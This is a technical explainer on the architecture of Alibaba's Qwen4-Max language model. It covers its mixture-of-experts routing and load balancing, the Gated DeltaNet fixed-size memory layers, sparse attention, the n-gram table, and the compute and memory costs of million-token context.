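# The architecture of Qwen4-Max: sparse experts, attention design and million-token context

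## What Qwen4-Max is and the terms its design uses

Qwen4-Max is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in November 2026. It is the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen family of AI models and the first model of the Qwen4 generation. Like other language models, it takes in a sequence of tokens and produces more of them, one at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or piece of an image or video that the model processes as one unit. Qwen4-Max accepts up to a million tokens of text, images and video in a single prompt. Its backbone, the main stack of layers, has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it uses only 71 billion of them to process each token.

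Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November. Developers could access it through a subscription called Token Plan, and early users could also try the model in Alibaba's own apps, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba made the model generally available on 16 November through QwenCloud, its cloud service for developers, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

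Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, the files that hold its parameters, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Outsiders can send the model prompts and measure the answers, but they cannot inspect its structure to count its layers. Much of what follows therefore rests on two smaller relatives with downloadable weights: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the Qwen4 architecture from August 2026, and Qwen4-35B-A3B, from 4 December. The Qwen team described Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at length in a technical paper, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* by Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026).

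### From tokens to a prediction

Qwen4-Max is a modified transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer repeatedly uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Software first splits the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen3.5, an earlier generation, has about 250,000 entries. For each entry, the model stores a learned list of numbers called an embedding, which has 2,560 numbers in Flash-Next. The embedding is the starting value of the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The embedding does not depend on the surrounding text, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

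The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs. The first is to move information between tokens, which in a standard transformer is the work of attention. From each hidden state the layer computes three shorter lists by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The query works like a search term, the key like a label that search terms can match, and the value is the content behind the label. To update token $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

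$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. In the sentence "Anna put the letter in the drawer and locked it", a well-trained model might put a large weight on "drawer" when the layer updates "it", so that information from "drawer" is added to the hidden state of "it". This mechanism is called full attention. Layers usually run several copies of it in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices.

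The second job is to process each token by itself. A feed-forward network does this by multiplying the hidden state by a large matrix, applying a simple non-linear function, and multiplying by another matrix to get back to the original size. Qwen4-Max uses a mixture of experts (MoE) in place of a single feed-forward network. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have 2.4 trillion parameters but use only 71 billion for each token.

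The layer adds the result of each job to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so the hidden state is a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream. It gives even the first layer a direct path to the output, and very deep networks are hard to train without it.

After the last layer, an output head converts the final hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During training the actual next token is known, and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and cutting the average loss by 0.01 raises the geometric mean of $p$ by about 1%. Many of the design choices in the Flash-Next paper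 are based on differences of that size.

### Why long inputs are costly

Full attention compares every token with itself and every earlier token. For $n$ tokens, each head of each attention layer makes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, or about 500,000 for a prompt of a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a prompt of a million. A prompt a thousand times as long therefore needs about a million times the work. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, so its work grows only in proportion to the length.

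Attention also takes memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes its answer, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that lists the settings from Flash-Next's official model card, the model's attention layers have two key-value heads of 256 numbers each. Each token therefore adds 1,024 numbers to the cache of every such layer (512 for keys and 512 for values), and a million tokens add about a billion per layer. With full attention, the chip has to read all of them for every token it generates.

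Computation and data movement mainly slow different stages. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process many tokens at once. Qiu and colleagues find that attention computation dominates this stage on long inputs. In decode, the model generates the answer token by token, and moving data in and out of memory takes most of the time. A design that reduced only the arithmetic would therefore still leave decode slow.

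Qwen4-Max uses two methods to limit the computation that long texts require. The first compresses all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. The computation per token then doesn't grow with the text, but a fixed-size memory cannot reproduce every detail of an unlimited text. The second method keeps every token but reads only a few at a time, which works as long as the model can find the right few with little computation.

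### The layout of Qwen4-Max

The fullest account of Alibaba's launch post comes from a long article on the Korean forum for the programming library PyTorch, Park's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The layout it describes repeats a group of four layers:

```
embedding
layer 1:   GDN  →  MoE
layer 2:   GDN  →  MoE     (plus the n-gram table)
layer 3:   GDN  →  MoE
layer 4:   QSA  →  MoE
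...the pattern GDN, GDN, GDN, QSA repeats...
output head  →  next token
MTP module   →  guesses at the tokens after it
```

Gated DeltaNet (GDN) is the layer with the fixed-size memory. Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) is an attention layer that reads only selected small blocks of earlier tokens. A small component called the indexer scores the blocks to find the relevant ones. Three of every four layers use GDN to keep a summary of the text so far, which takes little compute. Every fourth layer uses QSA, so it can retrieve a name or number from the original tokens when the summary no longer holds it exactly. In every layer, an MoE block follows the GDN or QSA component.

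Qwen4-Max also replaces the single running sum of a standard transformer's residual stream with four parallel branches. Each GDN, QSA and MoE block reads from these branches and writes back to them through learned gates. Qwen calls this Gated Residual (GR). The branches carry the hidden states forward whenever the model runs, and the gates act on them then too. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes only the residual's other role, as a shortcut for the signals that correct the model during training.

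At layer 2 the model uses an n-gram embedding, a large table of learned vectors indexed by short sequences of tokens. The headline figure of 2.4 trillion parameters covers only the backbone. The table adds 328 billion, for a total of about 2.73 trillion. If the table works as it does in Flash-Next, its vectors are set during training and the model does not add to them while running. In that case, Deutscher's comparison of the table to a cache that saves the results of frequent calculations is misleading.

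The last part is the multi-token prediction (MTP) module, which sits beside the output head. It quickly predicts several upcoming tokens so that the main model can check them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

### From Qwen3-Next to Qwen4

Most of this predates November. The line begins with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 11 September 2025, according to the copy of Qwen's release list at OproAI. (In Qwen's names, "80B" means 80 billion total parameters and "A3B" means 3 billion active ones.) A diagram in *Qwen3-Next Accelerates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows that this model already combined GDN layers, attention layers and a mixture of experts. Qwen3.5 followed on 16 February 2026, with a first model of 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Qwen kept the mix of GDN and attention through Qwen3.8, according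 to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a post by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models.

Qwen3.8-Max, the direct predecessor of Qwen4-Max, was a much larger model with the same design, and Alibaba described it as built on Qwen3.5. Alibaba released it on 2 August 2026 and published its weights within a week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that no earlier Max model had downloadable weights, and that the open version handles only text and has a shorter context than the hosted one. By keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, Alibaba has returned to its earlier practice with its largest models.

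Flash-Next came out later that month. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) presented it as an open preview of the architecture Alibaba intended for Qwen4. LMSYS compares it to Qwen3-Next, which played the same role for Qwen3.5 the year before. Both are small models that try out new parts before a large model depends on them. Flash-Next introduced QSA, the Gated Residual and the n-gram table to the line. Qwen4-Max adopted all three in November, with a backbone the same size as Qwen3.8-Max's and a quarter fewer active parameters.

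The most recent member of the family is Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model small enough for local use. Alibaba published its weights on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

| Model (2026) | Total parameters, without n-gram table | Active parameters | N-gram parameters | Context length | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | none | 1 million tokens in the cloud service, less in the open version | Downloadable, text only |
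| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August) | 125 billion | 6 billion | 51 billion | Trained on sequences of 256,000 tokens, tested up to 1 million | Downloadable |
| Qwen4-Max (November) | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 328 billion | 1 million tokens | Not published |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (December) | about 35 billion | about 3.8 billion | about 20 billion | 1,048,576 tokens | Downloadable, Apache 2.0 licence |

Sources give different sizes for the smallest model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, mostly because they count different things. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters, compared with the 35 billion in the model's name. According to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a directory entry that summarises the model card, the larger figure also includes the n-gram table, at roughly 20 billion, and the MTP module, at 2 billion. TrustList puts the active parameters at 3 billion, as the name does, while oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*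 (2026), a summary of the launch article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the more exact figure of 3.8 billion.

The smaller models, Flash-Next and Qwen4-35B-A3B, have the same parts as Qwen4-Max but in different proportions. Qwen4-Max uses about 3% of its backbone for each token, Flash-Next about 5% and Qwen4-35B-A3B about 11%. The n-gram table is also larger relative to the backbone in the smaller models. It equals about 14% of the backbone in Qwen4-Max, about 41% in Flash-Next and about 57% in Qwen4-35B-A3B.

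### What Alibaba has and has not disclosed

Alibaba has published Qwen4-Max's three parameter counts (2.4 trillion, 71 billion and 328 billion), its context length, the kinds of input it accepts, the order of its layers, its four residual branches and the position of its n-gram table. It has also disclosed that the model has an MTP module and released a training loss curve. Park points out that the curve's horizontal axis shows the percentage of training completed, so the number of training tokens is unknown.

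Park's walkthrough of the architecture doesn't give the number of layers, the number of experts, the width of the hidden state or the experts, or the token budget for QSA, which limits how many earlier tokens a QSA layer reads at a time. The Gated Residual looked to Park like hyper-connections, an earlier family of designs, and the n-gram table looked like Engram, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He could not tell whether they were the same because, he notes, the launch post contains no detailed formulas.

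For Flash-Next, nearly all of this is public. It has 48 layers, 36 of them GDN and 12 QSA. Each MoE block has 512 experts. Each token uses ten chosen by the router and one shared by all tokens. The hidden state has 2,560 numbers, and QSA has a budget of 2,048 tokens. Qiu and colleagues give the formulas for GDN, QSA and the Gated Residual. They build on both hyper-connections and the DeepSeek work, cite them, and say what they changed, which settles Park's question for this model.

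Flash-Next's general mechanisms probably carry over to Qwen4-Max. The details Alibaba has disclosed about Qwen4-Max match Flash-Next: the three-to-one ratio of GDN to QSA, the four branches and the table at layer 2. Alibaba also said at the launch that the smaller Qwen4 models would share the flagship's lineage and training methods. It would be odd to preview an architecture, keep its visible features and change the underlying mathematics, though nothing published rules that out.

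Qwen4-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them plus a shared one, so the number of experts already varies between the two open models. Qwen4-Max's backbone is 19 times as large as Flash-Next's, so it must have more layers, wider layers, more experts or some mixture of these, but nobody outside Alibaba can say which. The QSA budget may or may not have changed.

Test results need even more caution because Qiu and colleagues ran many of their comparisons on models smaller than Flash-Next, often with 25 billion parameters. They warn that training models with trillions of parameters brings instabilities that small experiments never show. A gain measured at 25 billion parameters is good evidence about why the Qwen team chose a component, but much weaker evidence about how much that component contributes to Qwen4-Max.

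## Mixture of experts: using 71 billion of 2.4 trillion parameters per token

Doubling the size of the feed-forward networks in a standard transformer doubles the work they do for each token. A mixture of experts leaves most of its experts unused for any one token, so the model can store far more parameters than it computes with.

The model picks experts separately for every token in every layer, so a token passing through the 48 layers of Flash-Next gets 48 selections. The 95 billion active parameters of Qwen3.8-Max are the count for a single token, although The Decoder, a technology news site, described them as active "per query". Different tokens use different experts, so over a long answer the model uses most of its weights.

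### One block, step by step

The router is a small learned matrix with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state $x$ gives one score per expert. A softmax, the function that also produces attention weights, turns the scores into positive weights $g_i(x)$ that sum to one. The block keeps the $k$ largest weights, runs only the experts they belong to, and adds up the outputs in proportion to the weights. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, a paper from the Qwen team and two universities, write this as

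$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Qwen's recent models add a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router's scores. It can learn what nearly all tokens need, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it again. In Qwen3.5, a learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the shared expert's output, according to Keras' *Qwen3_5MoeBackbone model*, a page of software documentation. The full output is then

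$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x) + \sigma(w \cdot x)\, E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

where $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Qwen team's paper on Flash-Next doesn't say whether the newer design keeps this gate.

Take a block with four experts that uses two for each token, and suppose the router gives a token the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.237, 0.032, 0.644 and 0.087, so the block runs experts 1 and 3 and skips the other two. To keep the numbers short, let the hidden state have only two entries. If expert 1 returns (0, 4) and expert 3 returns (2, 0), the weighted sum is

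$$0.237 \times (0, 4) + 0.644 \times (2, 0) \approx (1.29,\ 0.95)$$

If the shared expert returns (1, 1) and its gate is 0.5, it adds (0.5, 0.5), bringing the block's output to about (1.79, 1.45). Many implementations first rescale the two chosen weights to sum to one, which would make them 0.27 and 0.73.

The weights also let the router learn. Because each weight multiplies an expert's output, training can raise the weight of an expert whose output reduced the loss. A skipped expert doesn't affect the output, so it learns nothing from that token.

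### Keeping the experts in use

This way of learning tends to make a router overuse some experts. Early in training, a few experts get slightly higher scores by chance. They then process more tokens and improve faster, so the router scores them higher still. Qiu, Huang and colleagues warn that such experts soon dominate their layer and leave the rest of its parameters redundant. The imbalance also wastes hardware, because large models keep their experts on different chips and a layer cannot finish until the chip with the most tokens does.

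Researchers have long used a training penalty to discourage this. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes one based on how unevenly the router loads the experts, and reports that stronger versions reduced the load on the busiest expert. Because the penalty took time to work, the networks had to start out roughly balanced to keep overloaded chips from running out of memory.

The version now in common use is

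$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average weight it gives that expert. Training adds a small multiple of this to the ordinary loss. In the four-expert block, perfectly even routing gives every expert $f_i = 0.5$ and $P_i = 0.25$, so the balancing loss is $4 \times (4 \times 0.5 \times 0.25) = 2$. If every token goes to experts 1 and 2, and the average weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss rises to $4 \times (0.4 + 0.4) = 3.2$. Training lowers it by reducing the weights $P_i$, and the pressure on each weight is proportional to $f_i$, so the busiest experts lose the most.

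The result depends heavily on which tokens the formula covers. Training software splits each batch into micro-batches, which different chips process in parallel. Most open-source frameworks computed the balancing loss inside each micro-batch, which holds just a few sequences, often all from one domain. If a micro-batch contains only code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, so none of them can specialise in it.

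Suppose one micro-batch is all code and another is all prose. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4, with the same weights as before. If the balancing loss is computed separately for each micro-batch, it is 3.2 for both. If it is computed over the two together, each expert receives half the tokens and an average weight of 0.25, so the loss is 2, the value for perfect balance. The loss therefore penalises the router for specialising only when it is computed separately for each micro-batch.

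Qiu, Huang and colleagues therefore compute $f_i$ over the whole batch, which they call the global batch. The chips only have to exchange one count per expert. Each chip multiplies the shared $f_i$ by its own $P_i$, and the average over the chips equals the loss for the full batch. If there are too few chips to process the batch at once, a buffer adds up the counts from successive micro-batches. Qiu and colleagues put the added delay at under 3% in a suitable configuration.

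They tested the change on models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. In the 15-billion model, trained on 400 billion tokens, they computed $f_i$ over 512 sequences instead of 16. Average perplexity on held-out text fell from 5.78 to 5.60. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.03. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 48.1% to 54.3%, but the score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, did not improve. In the 43-billion model, perplexity fell from 5.86 to 5.78.

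The gain from global balancing came from the variety of the tokens, rather than from the steadier estimate of $f_i$ that a larger sample gives. A control experiment used random tokens from the whole batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. In the smallest model, this gave a perplexity of 8.04, the same as full global balancing, compared with 8.17 for ordinary micro-batches. The experts also specialised more under global balancing. Many handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens, while with micro-batch balancing no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in any plotted domain.

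Global balancing allows imbalance within any part of the batch, which is a drawback in practice. When many users ask about code at once, the chips that hold the code experts may have more work than the others.

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, the launch article for its September 2025 flagship, lists this loss as part of the model's architecture. The evidence for Qwen4 is indirect. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, by the Qwen team, cites *Demons in the Detail* when discussing how a larger batch gives every expert enough varied tokens at each step, which plausibly helps it specialise, but it doesn't name the balancing loss the team used. Neither Deutscher's launch report on Qwen4-Max nor *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions a balancing loss. Qwen probably still uses the method, since five of the ten people who wrote *Demons in the Detail* are also core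 contributors to the Flash-Next paper, but no Qwen4 source confirms it.

### How much computation the design saves

The 71 billion active parameters of Qwen4-Max are 3.0% of its backbone, against 4.0% for the 95 billion of Qwen3.8-Max.

Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Running one token through Qwen4-Max therefore takes roughly 2 × 71 billion = 142 billion operations, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. The figure for Qwen3.8-Max is about 190 billion. A dense model of the same size would use all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token and need 4.8 trillion operations, 34 times as many as Qwen4-Max.

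Training computation also grows with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Flash-Next has about a third as many active parameters as Qwen's earlier 397-billion-parameter model and trained on about a third as many tokens, so the Qwen team put its training computation at roughly a ninth of the earlier model's.

In Flash-Next, the experts hold 97% of the backbone's parameters, assuming the shared expert is the same size as the rest. SemiAnalysis gives the width of each expert's inner layer as 640, and the hidden state has 2,560 numbers. The experts use SwiGLU, a feed-forward design with two matrices leading into the inner layer and one leading out, so each expert has 3 × 2,560 × 640 ≈ 4.9 million parameters. With 513 experts per layer, including the shared one, the 48 layers have 121 billion expert parameters.

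In Flash-Next, each token uses 11 experts per layer, which together account for 2.6 billion of the model's 6 billion active parameters. The other 3.4 billion are mostly in parts that every token uses, such as the GDN and QSA layers. Cutting the routed experts from ten per token to five would therefore reduce the active parameters by only about a fifth.

### Why memory and data movement limit the gain

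Sparsity does not reduce the space the weights take up. The router in each layer cannot choose experts until the previous layer has finished, so the experts a token will need are not known in advance, and the system has to keep all of them quickly accessible. The backbone of Qwen4-Max takes up 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter and 4.8 terabytes at two. Neither figure includes the 328 billion parameters of the n-gram table.

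At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need nine chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, leaving little room for the KV cache. NVIDIA says that deploying Qwen3.8-Max, which has a backbone of the same size, takes data-centre-scale hardware, and its guide uses a system with 72 linked processors. Cutting the active parameters from 95 to 71 billion does not change this requirement.

The amount of data the chips have to read depends on how many tokens they process together. For a single token, Qwen4-Max reads about 71 gigabytes of weights at one byte each, far less than the full 2.4 terabytes. But tokens in a batch choose different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that at least one token needs. If tokens choose independently and evenly, the share of routed experts that a batch of $B$ tokens uses in one layer is

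$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{B}$$

With Flash-Next's 10 of 512 routed experts, this gives:

| Tokens processed together | Share of routed experts read | Average tokens per expert read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.1 |
| 32 | 47% | 1.3 |
| 128 | 92% | 2.7 |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 20 |

With a batch of 128 tokens, the chips read nearly every expert, but each expert processes fewer than three tokens. A dense layer would use each weight for all 128. If a chip can do 500 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each one-byte weight requires two operations per token, the chip must use each weight for 250 tokens to stay busy. A dense model reaches that with a batch of 250 tokens, but Flash-Next's experts need a batch 51 times as large, or about 12,800 tokens.

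A long prompt supplies enough tokens to fill the batch by itself, so prefill gets most of the saving in computation. In decode, each conversation adds only one or a few tokens per step, so an operator needs thousands of simultaneous conversations to fill the batch, each of which needs memory for its own KV cache. With a medium-sized batch, the chips read almost as much data as they would for a dense model of the same total size, and spend much of their time waiting for it.

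Splitting the experts across chips adds communication. In each layer, the system sends a token's hidden state to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collects the results. SemiAnalysis lists this all-to-all traffic, along with memory bandwidth, as a drawback of mixtures of experts. For Flash-Next, sending 2,560 numbers of two bytes each to ten experts takes about 51 kilobytes per layer, and returning the results takes the same amount. Over 48 layers, that adds up to about 4.9 megabytes per token, or 63 gigabytes for the batch of 12,800 tokens. Real systems can send less by using lower precision, or by sending a single copy when several chosen experts are on the same chip.

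This traffic grows with the number of experts each token uses. The number of experts the model stores has no direct effect on it, so a designer can add experts without increasing the traffic per token if there is memory to hold them.

### The expert layouts Qwen has disclosed

The two open models divide their experts differently. The figures for the smaller one come from *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026).

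| Model | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Share of routed experts used | Active share of backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 512 | 10 routed, 1 shared | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 routed, 1 shared | 3.1% | about 11% |
| Qwen4-Max | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | 3.0% |

Many small experts give the router more ways to combine them. Flash-Next can choose ten experts from 512 in about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways, and Qwen4-35B-A3B can choose eight from 256 in about $4 \times 10^{14}$. Most of those combinations will never be useful, but having so many lets the router adjust the computation more finely to each token.

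We can't infer Qwen4-Max's design from either layout, but its published totals limit the share of expert parameters that each token uses. Every token also uses all the parameters outside the experts, so this share must be smaller than the active share of the whole backbone, which is about 3.0%.

This rules out the proportions of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses nine of its 257 experts, or 3.5% of the expert parameters if the shared expert is the same size as the others. Flash-Next's proportions would fit, and would leave about 20 billion parameters for everything outside the experts. Many other layouts would also fit, such as one that uses a shared expert and 16 of 1,024 routed experts.

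### How far the active share can fall

Qwen4-Max uses 3.0% of its parameters per token, which is low for a Qwen model but not far below earlier ones. Qwen3-Next used about 3.8%, and the first Qwen3.5 model used 4.3%. Alibaba has not published a test that isolates the effect of going from 4.0% to 3.0% in its largest models. Qwen4-Max scores higher than Qwen3.8-Max in Alibaba's tests, but it also has a new attention design, a new residual stream and an n-gram table. These changes may have offset a loss from using a smaller share of parameters, and the scores do not measure the size of any such loss.

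The Flash-Next paper includes a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to small training runs to predict the behaviour of larger ones. This one predicts the best learning rate and batch size, so it doesn't help determine what share of the parameters should be active either.

In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues took a 3.4-billion-parameter model with 64 routed experts and raised the number used per token from four to six, keeping the model's total size fixed. This helped less than computing the balancing loss over eight sequences instead of two. Going from two sequences to 128 lowered perplexity from 7.38 to 7.21, so the extra experts must have lowered it by less than 0.17, or about 2%. They describe using six experts instead of four as 50% more expert computation, but the model also has four shared experts. If these are the same size as the routed ones, the increase was only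 25%, from eight experts per token to ten.

The experiment, read in reverse, suggests that a model can use somewhat fewer experts per token and lose little performance. But it used micro-batch balancing, which kept the experts from specialising, and extra experts may help more when they specialise. Results from a model with 3.4 billion parameters are also weak evidence about one with 2.4 trillion.

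*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares much larger models in a less controlled comparison. The base version of Flash-Next beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B on all 14 benchmarks, although the dense model uses more than four times as many parameters per token. The margin was 12 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and only 0.1 on GSM8K. A large set of experts can evidently make up for much less computation per token, but Flash-Next also had the n-gram table and the new residual stream, both of which lowered the loss in the team's tests.

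Flash-Next scored higher than the 397-billion-parameter model with 17 billion active parameters on eight benchmarks and lower on six. It trailed most on MultiPL-E, a coding test in several programming languages, by 2.6 points, and on MATH, by 1.6. Those gaps might be due to its fewer active parameters, fewer total parameters or shorter training, but the comparison cannot separate these effects.

The team also held total parameters constant and replaced experts with n-gram table entries, up to half of the total. The loss stayed between 1.197 and 1.202, and benchmark scores did not clearly improve over the version with experts alone. At the largest replacement, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 44.4 to 42.6. Replacing many of the experts with a lookup table therefore did little harm, which suggests that the last experts added to a very sparse model contribute much less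 than the first.

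## Gated DeltaNet: a fixed-size memory of earlier tokens

Three of every four layers in Qwen4-Max are Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers. Each head of a GDN layer stores information about earlier tokens in a single fixed-size matrix, called its state, rather than keeping a separate record of each token. The layer updates the state for every new token and uses it to compute that token's output. Because the state never grows, new information has to share space with old information, and the update rule determines what the layer can retrieve later.

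### Storing associations in a matrix

GDN builds on linear attention. In full attention, the softmax makes the weight of each earlier token depend on all the others, so the layer needs every key again whenever a new query arrives. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the product of query and key directly as the weight. The same query then appears in every term of the sum, so the layer can add up the keys and values first and apply the query last:

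$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j = S_t^\top q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The product $k_t v_t^\top$ is a matrix with one entry for every pairing of a number in the key with a number in the value. After adding this matrix to the state $S$, the layer can discard the key and the value.

A query equal to a stored key returns the matching value, as long as all keys have length one and are at right angles. Suppose the values are single numbers and the layer stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1). The state is (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, it overlaps the first. The state becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4), and the same query returns 6. If both values have the same key, the layer can return only their sum.

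### The gated delta rule

GDN uses each new value to correct what the state already holds under that key. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the rule that each head follows in Flash-Next:

$$\tilde S_{t-1} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$$

$$e_t = v_t - \tilde S_{t-1}^\top k_t$$

$$S_t = \tilde S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t e_t^\top$$

$$y_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The head first decays the whole state by multiplying it by $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1. It then reads the value the state holds under the new key, $\tilde S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and subtracts this from the new value to get the error $e_t$. Next it writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the error back under the same key. In the last equation, the head reads the updated state with the token's query to produce the output.

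In a simple example, the state is a single number, the key is 1, the decay is 0.9 and the write strength is 0.5. The state starts at 0, so writing the value 3 gives an error of 3, and the head stores half of it, 1.5. When the value 5 arrives under the same key, the stored 1.5 first decays to 1.35. The error is then 5 − 1.35 = 3.65. The head adds half of it, 1.825, so the new state is 1.35 + 1.825 = 3.175. Additive storage without gates would hold 3 + 5 = 8.

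With a write strength of 1, the head would store exactly 5. At 0.5, even repeated writes of 5 would bring the state only to about 4.55, because the decay removes a little of it before each write.

Combining the first three equations shows what each gate does:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The decay gate $\alpha_t$ fades everything in the state equally. The write gate $\beta_t$ erases only along the direction of the new key and leaves anything stored at right angles to it alone. In the earlier example with overlapping keys, a head with no decay and a write strength of 1 ends with the state (4.92, 2.56). The second key now returns exactly 5, instead of the 6.8 that additive storage gives. But the first key returns 4.92 instead of 3, so the correction has damaged the older entry.

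Each head computes both gates from the token's hidden state $x_t$:

$$\beta_t = \sigma(W_\beta x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \exp\left[-\exp(A)\,\text{softplus}(W_\alpha x_t + b_\alpha)\right]$$

Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is always positive, which keeps $\alpha_t$ below 1. A constant decay of 0.9 halves a stored value in about seven tokens, and a decay of 0.999 takes about 700. Different heads can therefore retain information over different time spans. A head can also skip an unimportant token by setting $\beta_t$ close to zero.

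Because $\beta_t$ appears in both terms of the combined equation, a head must erase the old value and write the new one with equal strength. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the two operations. This raised the average benchmark score from 52.07 to 53.11 in purely recurrent models, and from 52.25 to 53.97 in hybrids with sliding-window attention. Flash-Next still uses one gate for both.

### Convolution, normalisation and the output gate

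Before a token reaches the state, the layer prepares its query, key and value. The key, for example, is

$$k_t = \text{L2Norm}(\text{SiLU}(\text{ShortConv}(W_k x_t)))$$

The short convolution mixes each number in a token's list with the corresponding numbers from the few tokens before it. A key can then represent a word together with the word before it, which helps the layer distinguish two mentions of the same word. SiLU is the non-linear function $z\,\sigma(z)$. L2Norm divides the list by its Euclidean length, so every key has length one. Queries go through the same steps, and values go through all of them except L2Norm.

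The normalisation keeps the erase step stable. Each update multiplies what the state holds along the key by $\alpha_t(1 - \beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2)$. If the squared length of a key were 3 and the write strength 0.8, the factor in brackets would be −1.4, and repeated writes would make the stored number alternate in sign and grow. With keys of length one, the factor stays between 0 and 1.

After reading the state, the layer normalises the result and multiplies it by an output gate $g_t$, which it computes from the token's hidden state:

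$$g_t = \sigma(W_z x_t), \qquad o_t = W_o\,\big(g_t \odot \text{RMSNorm}(y_t)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and RMSNorm rescales a list to a standard size. The original GDN used SiLU for this gate, which has no upper limit, so an input of 10 multiplies the output by about 10. Qwen's version uses a sigmoid, which multiplies the output by a number between 0 and 1. The Qwen team reports consistent improvements from the change but gives no figures.

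The gain in a hybrid may be small. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the output gate entirely in *Olmo Hybrid*, a study led by the Allen Institute for AI. Models with only GDN layers got worse at every size, but hybrids with attention layers showed no consistent loss.

### FlashQLA: computing the updates in parallel

Each state depends on the one before it, which suits decode, but in prefill and training the chip should process thousands of tokens at once. Software therefore splits the text into chunks, processes the tokens in each chunk together with large matrix multiplications, and passes the state from one chunk to the next.

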